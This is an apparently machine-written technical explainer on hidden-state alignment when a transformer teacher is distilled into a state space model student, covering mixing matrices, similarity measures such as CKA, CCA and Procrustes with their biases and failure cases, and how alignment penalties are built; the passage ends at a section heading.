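# Aligning hidden states between a transformer teacher and a student of different architecture

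## Teachers, students and the hidden states between them

Hidden-state alignment is a method for training one neural network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. Training compares the two networks' internal vectors, layer by layer, as well as their outputs. The method can turn a trained transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, into a model of a different architecture that handles long texts more efficiently, such as a state space model. An engineer mainly wants to know whether the student performs well. Someone who hopes to apply what they have learned about the teacher's internals to the student also needs to know whether the student works in the same way or only has similar vectors at the points where training compared them.

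### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of repeated units called blocks. A block usually contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on each token's vector separately. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that attention is the only part of a transformer that acts across the sequence. After the last block, a matrix turns each vector into next-token probabilities.

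Each of the two layers adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, a token's residual stream is its embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The hidden state is the vector the network holds for one token at one layer. It has a few hundred coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

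Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so one hidden state carries results from many depths. The stream's coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two networks trained separately can therefore hold the same information in different coordinates. A converted student usually starts out better aligned because it inherits the teacher's embeddings and MLPs, and with them the teacher's coordinates.

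### Two ways to mix tokens

The part of a block that moves information between tokens is its sequence mixer. For a text of $T$ tokens, many sequence mixers take the form

$$Y = MX,$$

where $X$ has one row per token, $Y$ has one output row per token, and $M$ is a $T \times T$ table of weights, the mixing matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the weight of token $j$ in the output for token $i$. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero.

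In a transformer, three learned projections turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The mixer scores token $j$ for token $i$ by the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$, exponentiates the scores, and divides by their sum so that each row of weights adds up to 1. This is softmax attention:

$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V,$$

with $D$ the length of a query and the values $V$ in the place of $X$. The weights depend on the text, so $M$ is a new matrix for every input. An attention layer runs several such mixers, called heads, side by side and adds up their results. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs: the mixing matrix settles which tokens information comes from, while the value and output projections settle what information moves.

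Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product, $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function applied to queries and keys. The change looks small, but it lets the model sum over past tokens once and reuse the sum. Katharopoulos and colleagues write the result as a recurrence:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i), \qquad y_i^\top = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}.$$

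The first two equations update a memory and the third reads from it, while $z_i$ only normalises the weights. The memory stays the same size regardless of the number of tokens. But the exponential in softmax attention corresponds to a $\phi$ with infinitely many coordinates, so this construction can only approximate it with a finite memory.

Mamba-2, a state space model that Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, adds a controlled form of forgetting. For one coordinate $x_t$ of the value vector, its core is

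$$h_t = B_t x_t + a_t h_{t-1},$$

and the layer's output for that coordinate is

$$y_t = C_t^\top h_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input, so the model can keep its memory at one token and clear it at the next. $B_t$ acts as the key and $C_t$ as the query. Setting every $a_t$ to 1 gives linear attention without the normaliser. Papers on state space models often call $h_t$ a hidden state too, but it is the memory inside one sequence mixer, not the hidden state defined above, so "recurrent state" is a safer name.

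The recurrence contains no visible table of weights, but three tokens, numbered 0 to 2, are enough to bring one out. Start from $h_0 = B_0x_0$ and substitute each line into the next:

$$h_1 = a_1B_0x_0 + B_1x_1,$$

$$h_2 = a_2a_1B_0x_0 + a_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2.$$

Multiplying each recurrent state by its $C_t^\top$ gives the outputs, and collecting the terms gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_0\\ y_1\\ y_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} C_0^\top B_0 & 0 & 0\\ a_1C_1^\top B_0 & C_1^\top B_1 & 0\\ a_2a_1C_2^\top B_0 & a_2C_2^\top B_1 & C_2^\top B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_0\\ x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

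This again has the form $Y = MX$, with a lower-triangular $M$. Each entry is a query-key product, as in attention, multiplied by every forgetting factor between the two tokens. For example, suppose the recurrent state is a single number, every $B$ and $C$ equals 1, $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The recurrence gives 4, then $0.5\cdot4+2=4$, then $0.5\cdot4+1=3$. The last row of $M$ is $(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1)$, which gives the same final output, $0.25\cdot4+0.5\cdot2+1\cdot1=3$.

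A transformer and a Mamba-2 model both apply a lower-triangular matrix of weights, called a mixing matrix, to the same kind of input, which makes it possible to compare them layer by layer. MOHAWK, the conversion method in *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024), builds on this parallel, matching mixing matrices first, then hidden states, then predictions. The parallel also holds for newer designs such as *Mamba-3* (2026), which keeps the form $Y = (L \odot CB^\top)X$, where $L$ holds the forgetting factors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Mamba-3 also makes $L$ more expressive. The two families of matrices still differ, because Mamba-2 rows need not sum to 1 as softmax rows do, and because the fixed size of the recurrent state limits which matrices a Mamba-2 layer can produce.

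### Why convert, and how output distillation works

Softmax attention scores every pair of tokens, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the text's length. When the model generates text, it must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that grows with every token. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports that at a context of 256,000 tokens, Jamba-1.5, which combines attention layers with Mamba layers, needs a 9 GB cache, while a comparable transformer with 70 billion parameters needs 80 GB. Jamba's developers trained it as a mixed model from the start, so these figures measure the architecture's savings, not how well conversion works. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues) lists the applications most affected by these demands: reasoning over several long documents, work on large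 codebases, and agents that explore many courses of action at once.

Training a more efficient architecture from scratch means relearning what the transformer has already learned. Conversion instead replaces some or all of the transformer's attention layers and retrains briefly. Wang and colleagues initialised the new layers from the old ones, using the query projection for $C$, the key projection for $B$ and the value projection for $x$, and left the MLPs frozen. Dropping the softmax alone gave poor results, so they enlarged the recurrent state and trained further. On several tasks, their students, trained on 20 billion tokens, matched or beat Mamba models of similar size trained from scratch on 1.2 trillion tokens. Their best-known students kept a quarter of the attention layers, which makes them hybrid students (converted models that retain some softmax attention).

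The standard way to train the student is output distillation. Teacher and student process the same text, and at every position the loss measures how far the student's next-token probabilities lie from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})\;\|\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})\big).$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to position $t$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Matching a full distribution gives the student more to learn from than the text alone. If the teacher puts 70% on "mat" and 20% on "rug", the student learns about both words, whichever one the text contains.

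The loss depends only on the final probabilities, so any hidden states that produce the same probabilities score equally well. An alignment penalty is meant to narrow this range of possible hidden states by adding to the loss when the student's differ from the teacher's.

### Features, probes and circuits

We can describe what a student inherits from its teacher in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. This is a working definition. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", and there is no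 agreed test for whether a direction is a real unit of the network's own processing.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. The researcher collects hidden states at one layer from texts with and without some property, then trains a linear classifier to separate them. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the property is linearly readable at that layer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe detects a correlation and can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output. They would use probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

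A circuit is a small set of connected components in a network that performs a particular task. A common test case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". To find the attention heads responsible, researchers replace the activity of chosen heads with activity recorded on a different sentence and check whether the answer changes accordingly. They then judge the proposed circuit by how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour, whether it includes anything unnecessary, and whether it leaves out anything that matters. Sharkey and colleagues consider current circuits weak at reproducing the network's behaviour, and note that a circuit can fit average behaviour on a task well but individual examples badly.

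### Same outputs, same information, same computation

A student can match its teacher in three ways: it can give the same outputs, the same information can be readable from its hidden states, or it can compute that information in the same way. A benchmark score is direct evidence only about outputs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between methods. Probing can show whether a network encodes a property, and replacing activity can show whether a component causes a behaviour, but finding the algorithm that connects input to behaviour requires circuit analysis.

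Within a single model, the features that a probe reads can differ from those that determine the output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained a probe for toxic content on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and traced which internal features fed the probe and which fed the next token. Removing features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed the generated token in none of the prompts. Removing features that fed only the next token changed that token every time and moved the score by less than one point. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe-only features also changed the token in a quarter of prompts. A student could in principle lose the toxicity signal and still produce the teacher's next word. This is less likely under output distillation than the experiment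 might suggest, because distillation matches whole distributions over many texts, and information that doesn't affect the output in one prompt may affect it in another.

Identical outputs are even weaker evidence that two models perform the same computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six transformer programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the right answer, while the other two count and look for duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each program, and all 600 models scored at least 96%. Sun and Toneva built in these differences, but training produces differences too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of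 ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Circuits of different sizes may still implement the same algorithm, and the count depends on how strictly one defines "carried".

He and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with exactly the same input-output statistics at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

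Different computations can also produce equal hidden states. In the three-token example, the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1 produced the output 3. The weights 0.75, 0 and 0 also produce 3, from the first token alone, so a penalty on the output would be the same for both. If the last input changes from 1 to 5, the outputs become 7 and 3. Real value vectors have many coordinates, often 64 or 128 per head, which rules out most such coincidences in a short text. But when a text has more tokens than the vector has coordinates, many different rows of weights can again give the same output. A match on hidden states is therefore stronger evidence of a shared computation when it holds over a wider range of inputs.

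Sun and Toneva compared the hidden states of their permutation models with a score that measures, over many variants, how hard it is to tell two groups of models apart by linear similarity alone. Models that shared a program scored high. Models with different sorting programs averaged 0.43 against each other, and sorting models averaged 0.01 against counting models. Similar hidden states therefore did track a similar algorithm. But the method needs a family of variants for each model, made without changing how the model solves the task, whereas an alignment penalty compares one student with one teacher.

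## How to measure whether two sets of hidden states are alike

Both training with an alignment penalty and checking the result afterwards require a measure of how far the student's hidden states are from the teacher's. Researchers use several such measures, which can give completely different results for the same pair of models because each is unaffected by different kinds of changes to the hidden states.

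### Six measures

Every measure starts by running the same text through both models and recording the hidden states at one layer of each. Let $H$ be the teacher's matrix, with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $p$ coordinates, and let $\hat H$ be the student's, with $q$ columns. Here $p$ and $q$ are the widths of the two layers. It is standard to subtract each column's mean before computing any measure except L2 distance and cosine similarity.

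The squared L2 distance adds up the squared differences between entries, and cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors for each token:

$$\|H-\hat H\|_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2,\qquad \cos(h_i,\hat h_i)=\frac{h_i^\top\hat h_i}{\|h_i\|\,\|\hat h_i\|}.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both measures compare the states coordinate by coordinate, so the two models' states must have the same width, and rotating one model's states changes both measures. Doubling all of the student's states changes the L2 distance but not the cosine.

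Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows the coordinates to differ. It finds one weighted sum of the teacher's coordinates and one of the student's that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens, then a further pair uncorrelated with the previous ones, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\hat w_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Hw_i,\ \hat H\hat w_i).$$

The usual summary is the mean of the $\rho_i$. No invertible linear map (any rotation, stretch or skew that a second linear map could reverse) changes this score, because the weights can compensate for it. One argument for this property is that the network's next layer could also undo such a map and leave the output unchanged.

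Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised two objections to measures that, like CCA, are invariant to any invertible linear map. First, training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on those directions. Second, they proved that once the width reaches the number of samples, such a measure gives the same score for every full-rank set of states. A CCA score from 4,000 tokens is therefore uninformative for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The argument that the next layer can absorb any such map is also weaker in a transformer, because each layer first divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, which a rotation preserves and a general linear map does not.

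Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\big|\langle u_i,\,H_{\cdot j}\rangle\big|,$$

where $u_i$ is $Hw_i$ scaled to length 1 and $H_{\cdot j}$ is the teacher's $j$-th column. Correlations count for more along directions that account for more of the teacher's activity. Taking the weights from the student instead can give a different score. As Kornblith and colleagues list in their comparison, PWCCA is unaffected by scaling but not by rotation, since the weights add up absolute values coordinate by coordinate.

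The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|H-\hat HQ\|_F^2=\|H\|_F^2+\|\hat H\|_F^2-2\|\hat H^\top H\|_*.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. The best rotation can be computed without a search. If $\hat H^\top H$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the best rotation is $Q=UV^\top$ (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*). Dividing each matrix by its norm first removes the distance's dependence on scale and makes the squared distance run from 0 to 2. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the nuclear-norm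 formula also works when the widths differ.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tokens with one another inside each model before it compares the models. The matrix $HH^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of tokens in the teacher, and $\hat H\hat H^\top$ does the same for the student. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, read as long vectors:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle HH^\top,\hat H\hat H^\top\rangle}{\|HH^\top\|_F\,\|\hat H\hat H^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|\hat H^\top H\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\,\|\hat H^\top\hat H\|_F}.$$

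Linear CKA can compare hidden states of different widths because both tables of dot products are $n\times n$. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change their dot products, and scaling them doesn't change the result because the scale cancels. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of how close two tokens are. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

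| Measure | Unchanged by rotating one model's states | Unchanged by uniform scaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Allows different widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 distance | no | no | no | no |
| Cosine similarity | no | yes | no | no |
| CCA (mean) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | yes |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | only if normalised | no | yes, by the nuclear-norm formula |
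| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | yes |

### A rotated student and a student missing a feature

Suppose a teacher gives four tokens the hidden states $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. Each coordinate carries one feature, and the states vary more along the second. Each coordinate already has mean zero across the tokens, and the squared norm of the whole set is 10.

Student A's states are the teacher's states rotated by 90 degrees: $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. Student B's states are the teacher's states with the first coordinate set to zero: $(0,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. The rotation loses no information, but zeroing the first coordinate gives the first two tokens the same state, so they can no longer be distinguished.

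| Measure | Student A (rotated) | Student B (feature missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 distance | 20 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 for every token | 1 for two tokens, undefined for two |
| Canonical correlations | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| PWCCA, teacher's weights | 1 | 0.67 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0 | 2 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.97 |

By L2 distance, the student that kept everything is ten times worse than the one that lost a feature. CKA puts them in the right order but barely separates them. For student B, $H^\top H$ has 2 and 8 on its diagonal, while $\hat H^\top H$ and $\hat H^\top\hat H$ both have 0 and 8, so

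$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{8^2}{\sqrt{2^2+8^2}\cdot 8}\approx 0.97.$$

If the student had lost the second feature and kept the first, CKA would be 0.24. The canonical correlations would still be 1 and 0, because CCA weights low-variance and high-variance features equally. PWCCA falls in between, but it gives 1 when the weights are taken from student B, because a model has no activity along a direction it has lost, so that direction gets zero weight.

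Writing both scores in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of states varies most, second most and so on, shows where the difference comes from. Let $\lambda_i$ be the teacher's variance along its $i$-th component, $\mu_j$ the student's along its $j$-th, and $c_{ij}$ the correlation between the two. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

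whereas the sum of the squared canonical correlations is just $\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}^2$. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA in this way, as CCA with added variance weights. Each match counts in proportion to the product of two variances, so a direction with a tenth of the variance gets about a hundredth of the weight.

In the two-feature case, if the student drops the lower-variance feature, CKA falls by roughly $s^2/2$, where $s$ is that feature's share of the variance. Losing a feature with 1% of the variance therefore lowers CKA by only about 0.00005. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself. In the same case, that score would fall by 0.005,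 which is a hundred times as much but still easy to overlook.

The variance in a language model's hidden states is often spread very unevenly across dimensions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, and as much as 17% in one model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) looked at principal components instead, and found that one or two accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, including versions of GPT-2. In others, such as Llama-3-8B, reaching the same share took hundreds of components. If one component holds 90% of the teacher's variance, a student that reproduces only that component has a CKA above 0.99 with the teacher.

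Some researchers therefore remove the largest coordinates before computing CKA, so that a handful of them don't determine the score. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of distillation, recomputed its scores without the top 1% of coordinates. In every model it studied, the most active coordinate was 32 to 83 times the median. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five coordinates with the highest variance. CKA still weights the remaining coordinates by variance, which is a poor guide to importance. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the connection between two networks to a few directions, they found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much useful information it carried.

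### Testing the measures against behaviour

The worked example assumes that losing the first feature matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt looked for evidence of this in trained networks in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

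The specificity test used pairs of BERT models, an early family of language transformers, that differed only in their random training seed. Corresponding layers in such a pair should be similar. Under PWCCA, however, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, distinguishing layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart. CKA's advantage may depend on architecture, since *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) found it far better at matching layers between convolutional image networks than between vision transformers.

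The sensitivity test reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe to classify a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They counted the change as detectable once a measure's distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the usual distance between models trained from two random seeds. PWCCA reached that threshold with about 55% of the components deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

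They then built larger benchmarks to test how closely each measure's ranking of differences between networks matched the ranking of differences in behaviour. When the networks varied in depth and seed, the rank correlation with sentiment-probe accuracy was 0.905 for CKA, 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.829 for PWCCA. With deleted components, it was 0.751 for CKA, 0.860 for Procrustes and 0.870 for PWCCA. Procrustes never did badly where another measure did well, which is the main argument for it. All three did poorly at predicting which models, trained from different seeds, would fail on unusual test sentences involving antonyms or numbers, with no correlation above 0.25.

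These results are limited because most of the tests treat a probe's accuracy as ground truth for what a hidden state contains, and a probe can read information that the network never uses. The models were also all small by current standards, and none was a converted student. No measure has proved best on broader benchmarks either. The public benchmark ReSi covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tests new measures against 24 existing ones on ReSi and calls the measures' performance "very task-dependent".

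### Changing the score without changing the network

A measure can also report a large difference where there is no difference in function. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how little it takes. Make a copy of a set of hidden states, split the points into two groups, and shift one group by a distance $c$ in any direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

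$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\|\bar h_S\|^2}{\overline{\|h\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}},\qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the smaller group's share of the points, $\bar h_S$ is that group's mean before the shift, the denominator is the average squared length of a state, and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions over which the variance spreads. If the smaller group is a single token among 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001, so one outlier can bring the score of two otherwise identical sets close to zero. Even so, the next layer's output stays exactly the same if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

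Davari and colleagues took states from the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and moved one group of them in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted states with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single point had a similar effect, but only when it was moved thousands of units. An outlier that far away would rarely occur by accident in such a network, but it is more plausible in some language models, which have very large activations.

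They also trained a network to reach chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.9% for the original, 85.5% for a version trained to raise the CKA between all layers, and 85.4% for one trained to lower it. They could make the grid of layer-to-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. A network trained for high CKA had moved some points from one class far away from everything else, although the training objective did not specify this. A few distant points dominate the dot products at every layer they pass through, so the layers get high CKA scores.

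Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that many uses of it never involve the changes they describe. The concern is greater when CKA is used as a training objective, as it is for block outputs in *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), because gradient descent will then find easy ways to raise the score if they exist. The experiment by Davari and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such a way, but it compared layers within one network, so it does not show that a student would learn to do the same.

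A score very close to 1 still carries some information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when linear CKA is high enough, the two sets of states are close after one rotation and one overall rescaling. But the required CKA is demanding, and closeness is measured in terms of total variance. Student B has a CKA of 0.97, yet after the best rotation and rescaling, its states leave 20% of the teacher's squared norm unexplained. CKA values are hard to interpret because they have no familiar scale, a criticism that *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also makes.

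### Too few samples

CKA has a further weakness when the number of samples is small relative to the width: unrelated models look alike. Take two sets of random states with no connection, $n$ samples each and $d$ independent coordinates of equal variance. The squared norm of their sample cross-covariance should be zero, but chance correlations give it an expected value of $d^2/(n-1)$, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Dividing by the corresponding value for each set with itself, about $d+d^2/n$, gives

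$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 tokens, two models that share nothing would score about 0.8. With 100,000 tokens they would score 0.04. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so this upward bias is usually smaller, but it is always present. More data also reduces random scatter. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) gives a bound on the scatter that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Averaging over many small batches reduces the scatter but does not remove the bias.

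The cure that Gröger and colleagues propose works for any measure. Shuffle the rows of one matrix so that the tokens no longer correspond, recompute the score, and repeat, in their case 200 times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes the new zero point $\tau$, and the calibrated score is

$$\max\!\left(\frac{\text{score}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

The same shuffling procedure applies to the common practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a good match is more likely to occur by chance. Each shuffled run therefore has to repeat the whole search.

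Calibration can overturn a finding. Earlier work had reported that as language models improve, their hidden states grow more similar to those of image models, a claim known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues tested this with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They reproduced the trend with ordinary CKA, but calibration reduced its correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts only how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Better language models therefore had more nearest neighbours in common with image models, but there was little sign that the distances between inputs also became more similar.

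*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA that runs from −1 to 1. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove the bias entirely. They study a relative of CKA that does have one, the squared distance between the two models' tables of token similarities, without CKA's normalisation. The estimator's error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. Unlike standard CKA, this distance does not run from 0 to 1, and they do not claim that it is better in general.

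Much of this work was designed for brain recordings, where samples are hard to collect and electrodes reach only a few neurons. Someone comparing two language models can record every coordinate and run as many tokens as they like. For image networks, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA settled by about 10,000 samples. The bias is a bigger problem when a training loop computes CKA on one batch at a time. Tokens from the same document also resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from five documents give much less information than 10,000 from separate documents, and a fair shuffle has to preserve that grouping.

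### Choosing a measure to fit the question

Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should be unaffected by exactly the changes that make no difference for the purpose at hand, and respond to all others. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) similarly locates the difficulty in deciding which properties of a hidden state are arbitrary and which are fundamental. On this view, the failures above are not defects in the measures, and whether student A resembles its teacher depends on the purpose of the comparison.

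If a converted student keeps the teacher's MLPs and output matrix frozen, those parts work only with states in the teacher's coordinates, so student A's rotated states would produce nonsense. L2 distance correctly shows this mismatch, while a CKA of 1 would be misleading. If all the student's weights are free to adapt, rotation is harmless, and Procrustes or CKA is a fairer measure. If the only question is whether a linear probe could still recover the teacher's features, a measure that is also unaffected by stretching is needed, such as CCA, computed on many more tokens than there are coordinates.

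The reply does not justify every use of a single score. Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures and stating what kind of similarity each one captures, which helps when the measures disagree. But a score that averages over directions cannot show which feature is missing, a limit that *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) acknowledges in its own use of CKA. To find the missing feature, it is better to use linear regression to predict each of the teacher's coordinates separately from the student's states. For student B, the regression explains all of the variance in the second coordinate and none in the first. In a real model, the regression would have to predict the teacher's states along directions that represent known features, instead of along individual coordinates.

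## How the match is turned into a training penalty

Choosing a measure is only part of designing an alignment penalty. It also has to be clear which layers to compare, at which point in the block, what to do when the two models have different widths, and whose hidden states each student block receives as input. Most versions fit a general formula that Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) give in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*:

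$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda\sum_{(s,t)}\mathrm{dist}\big(A_s\hat h_s,\ h_t\big).$$

The first term is the output distillation loss. The sum runs over the chosen pairs of student layer $s$ and teacher layer $t$, $A_s$ is an optional linear map for models of different widths, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Training updates the student and any $A_s$ but not the teacher.

### Which layers to pair

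If a conversion replaces only the sequence mixers, the student has as many blocks as the teacher, and each student block is paired with the teacher block at the same position. For a shallower student, the usual rule is to space the chosen teacher layers evenly, so a six-layer student of a twelve-layer teacher learns from every second layer. *ALP-KD* (2020) argues that a fixed choice may skip the teacher layers that matter most, since nobody knows before training which ones they are. It instead compares each student layer with a weighted combination of all the teacher's layers.

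The choice of which layers to pair seems to matter less than this debate suggests. Yu and colleagues distilled language models with 12 layers (or 12 in each half, for models with an encoder and a decoder) into students with three. They paired student layers with teacher layers in the normal order, in reverse, in random order, or all with the teacher's middle layer. One of their tasks, MNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another. Students that started from random weights scored 63.2% with output distillation alone, 72.5% with normal pairing, 69.3% with reverse pairing and 74.0% with middle-layer pairing. Students that started with weights copied from the teacher scored 77.4% without a hidden-state penalty and between 79.2% and 79.7% with any of the four pairings.

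Their explanation is that the directions from the student's hidden state to different teacher layers mostly form acute angles with one another, so any pairing pulls the student in roughly the same direction. This is expected when the student is further from all the teacher's layers than they are from one another. Pairing should matter more for a converted student, which starts much closer to its teacher, but the experiment did not test that.

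A student whose first layer imitates a late teacher layer does not reproduce the teacher's steps in order, yet it improves almost as much as a student whose layers are matched in order. An improvement from an alignment penalty is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned the teacher's intermediate computation.

### Where in the block to compare

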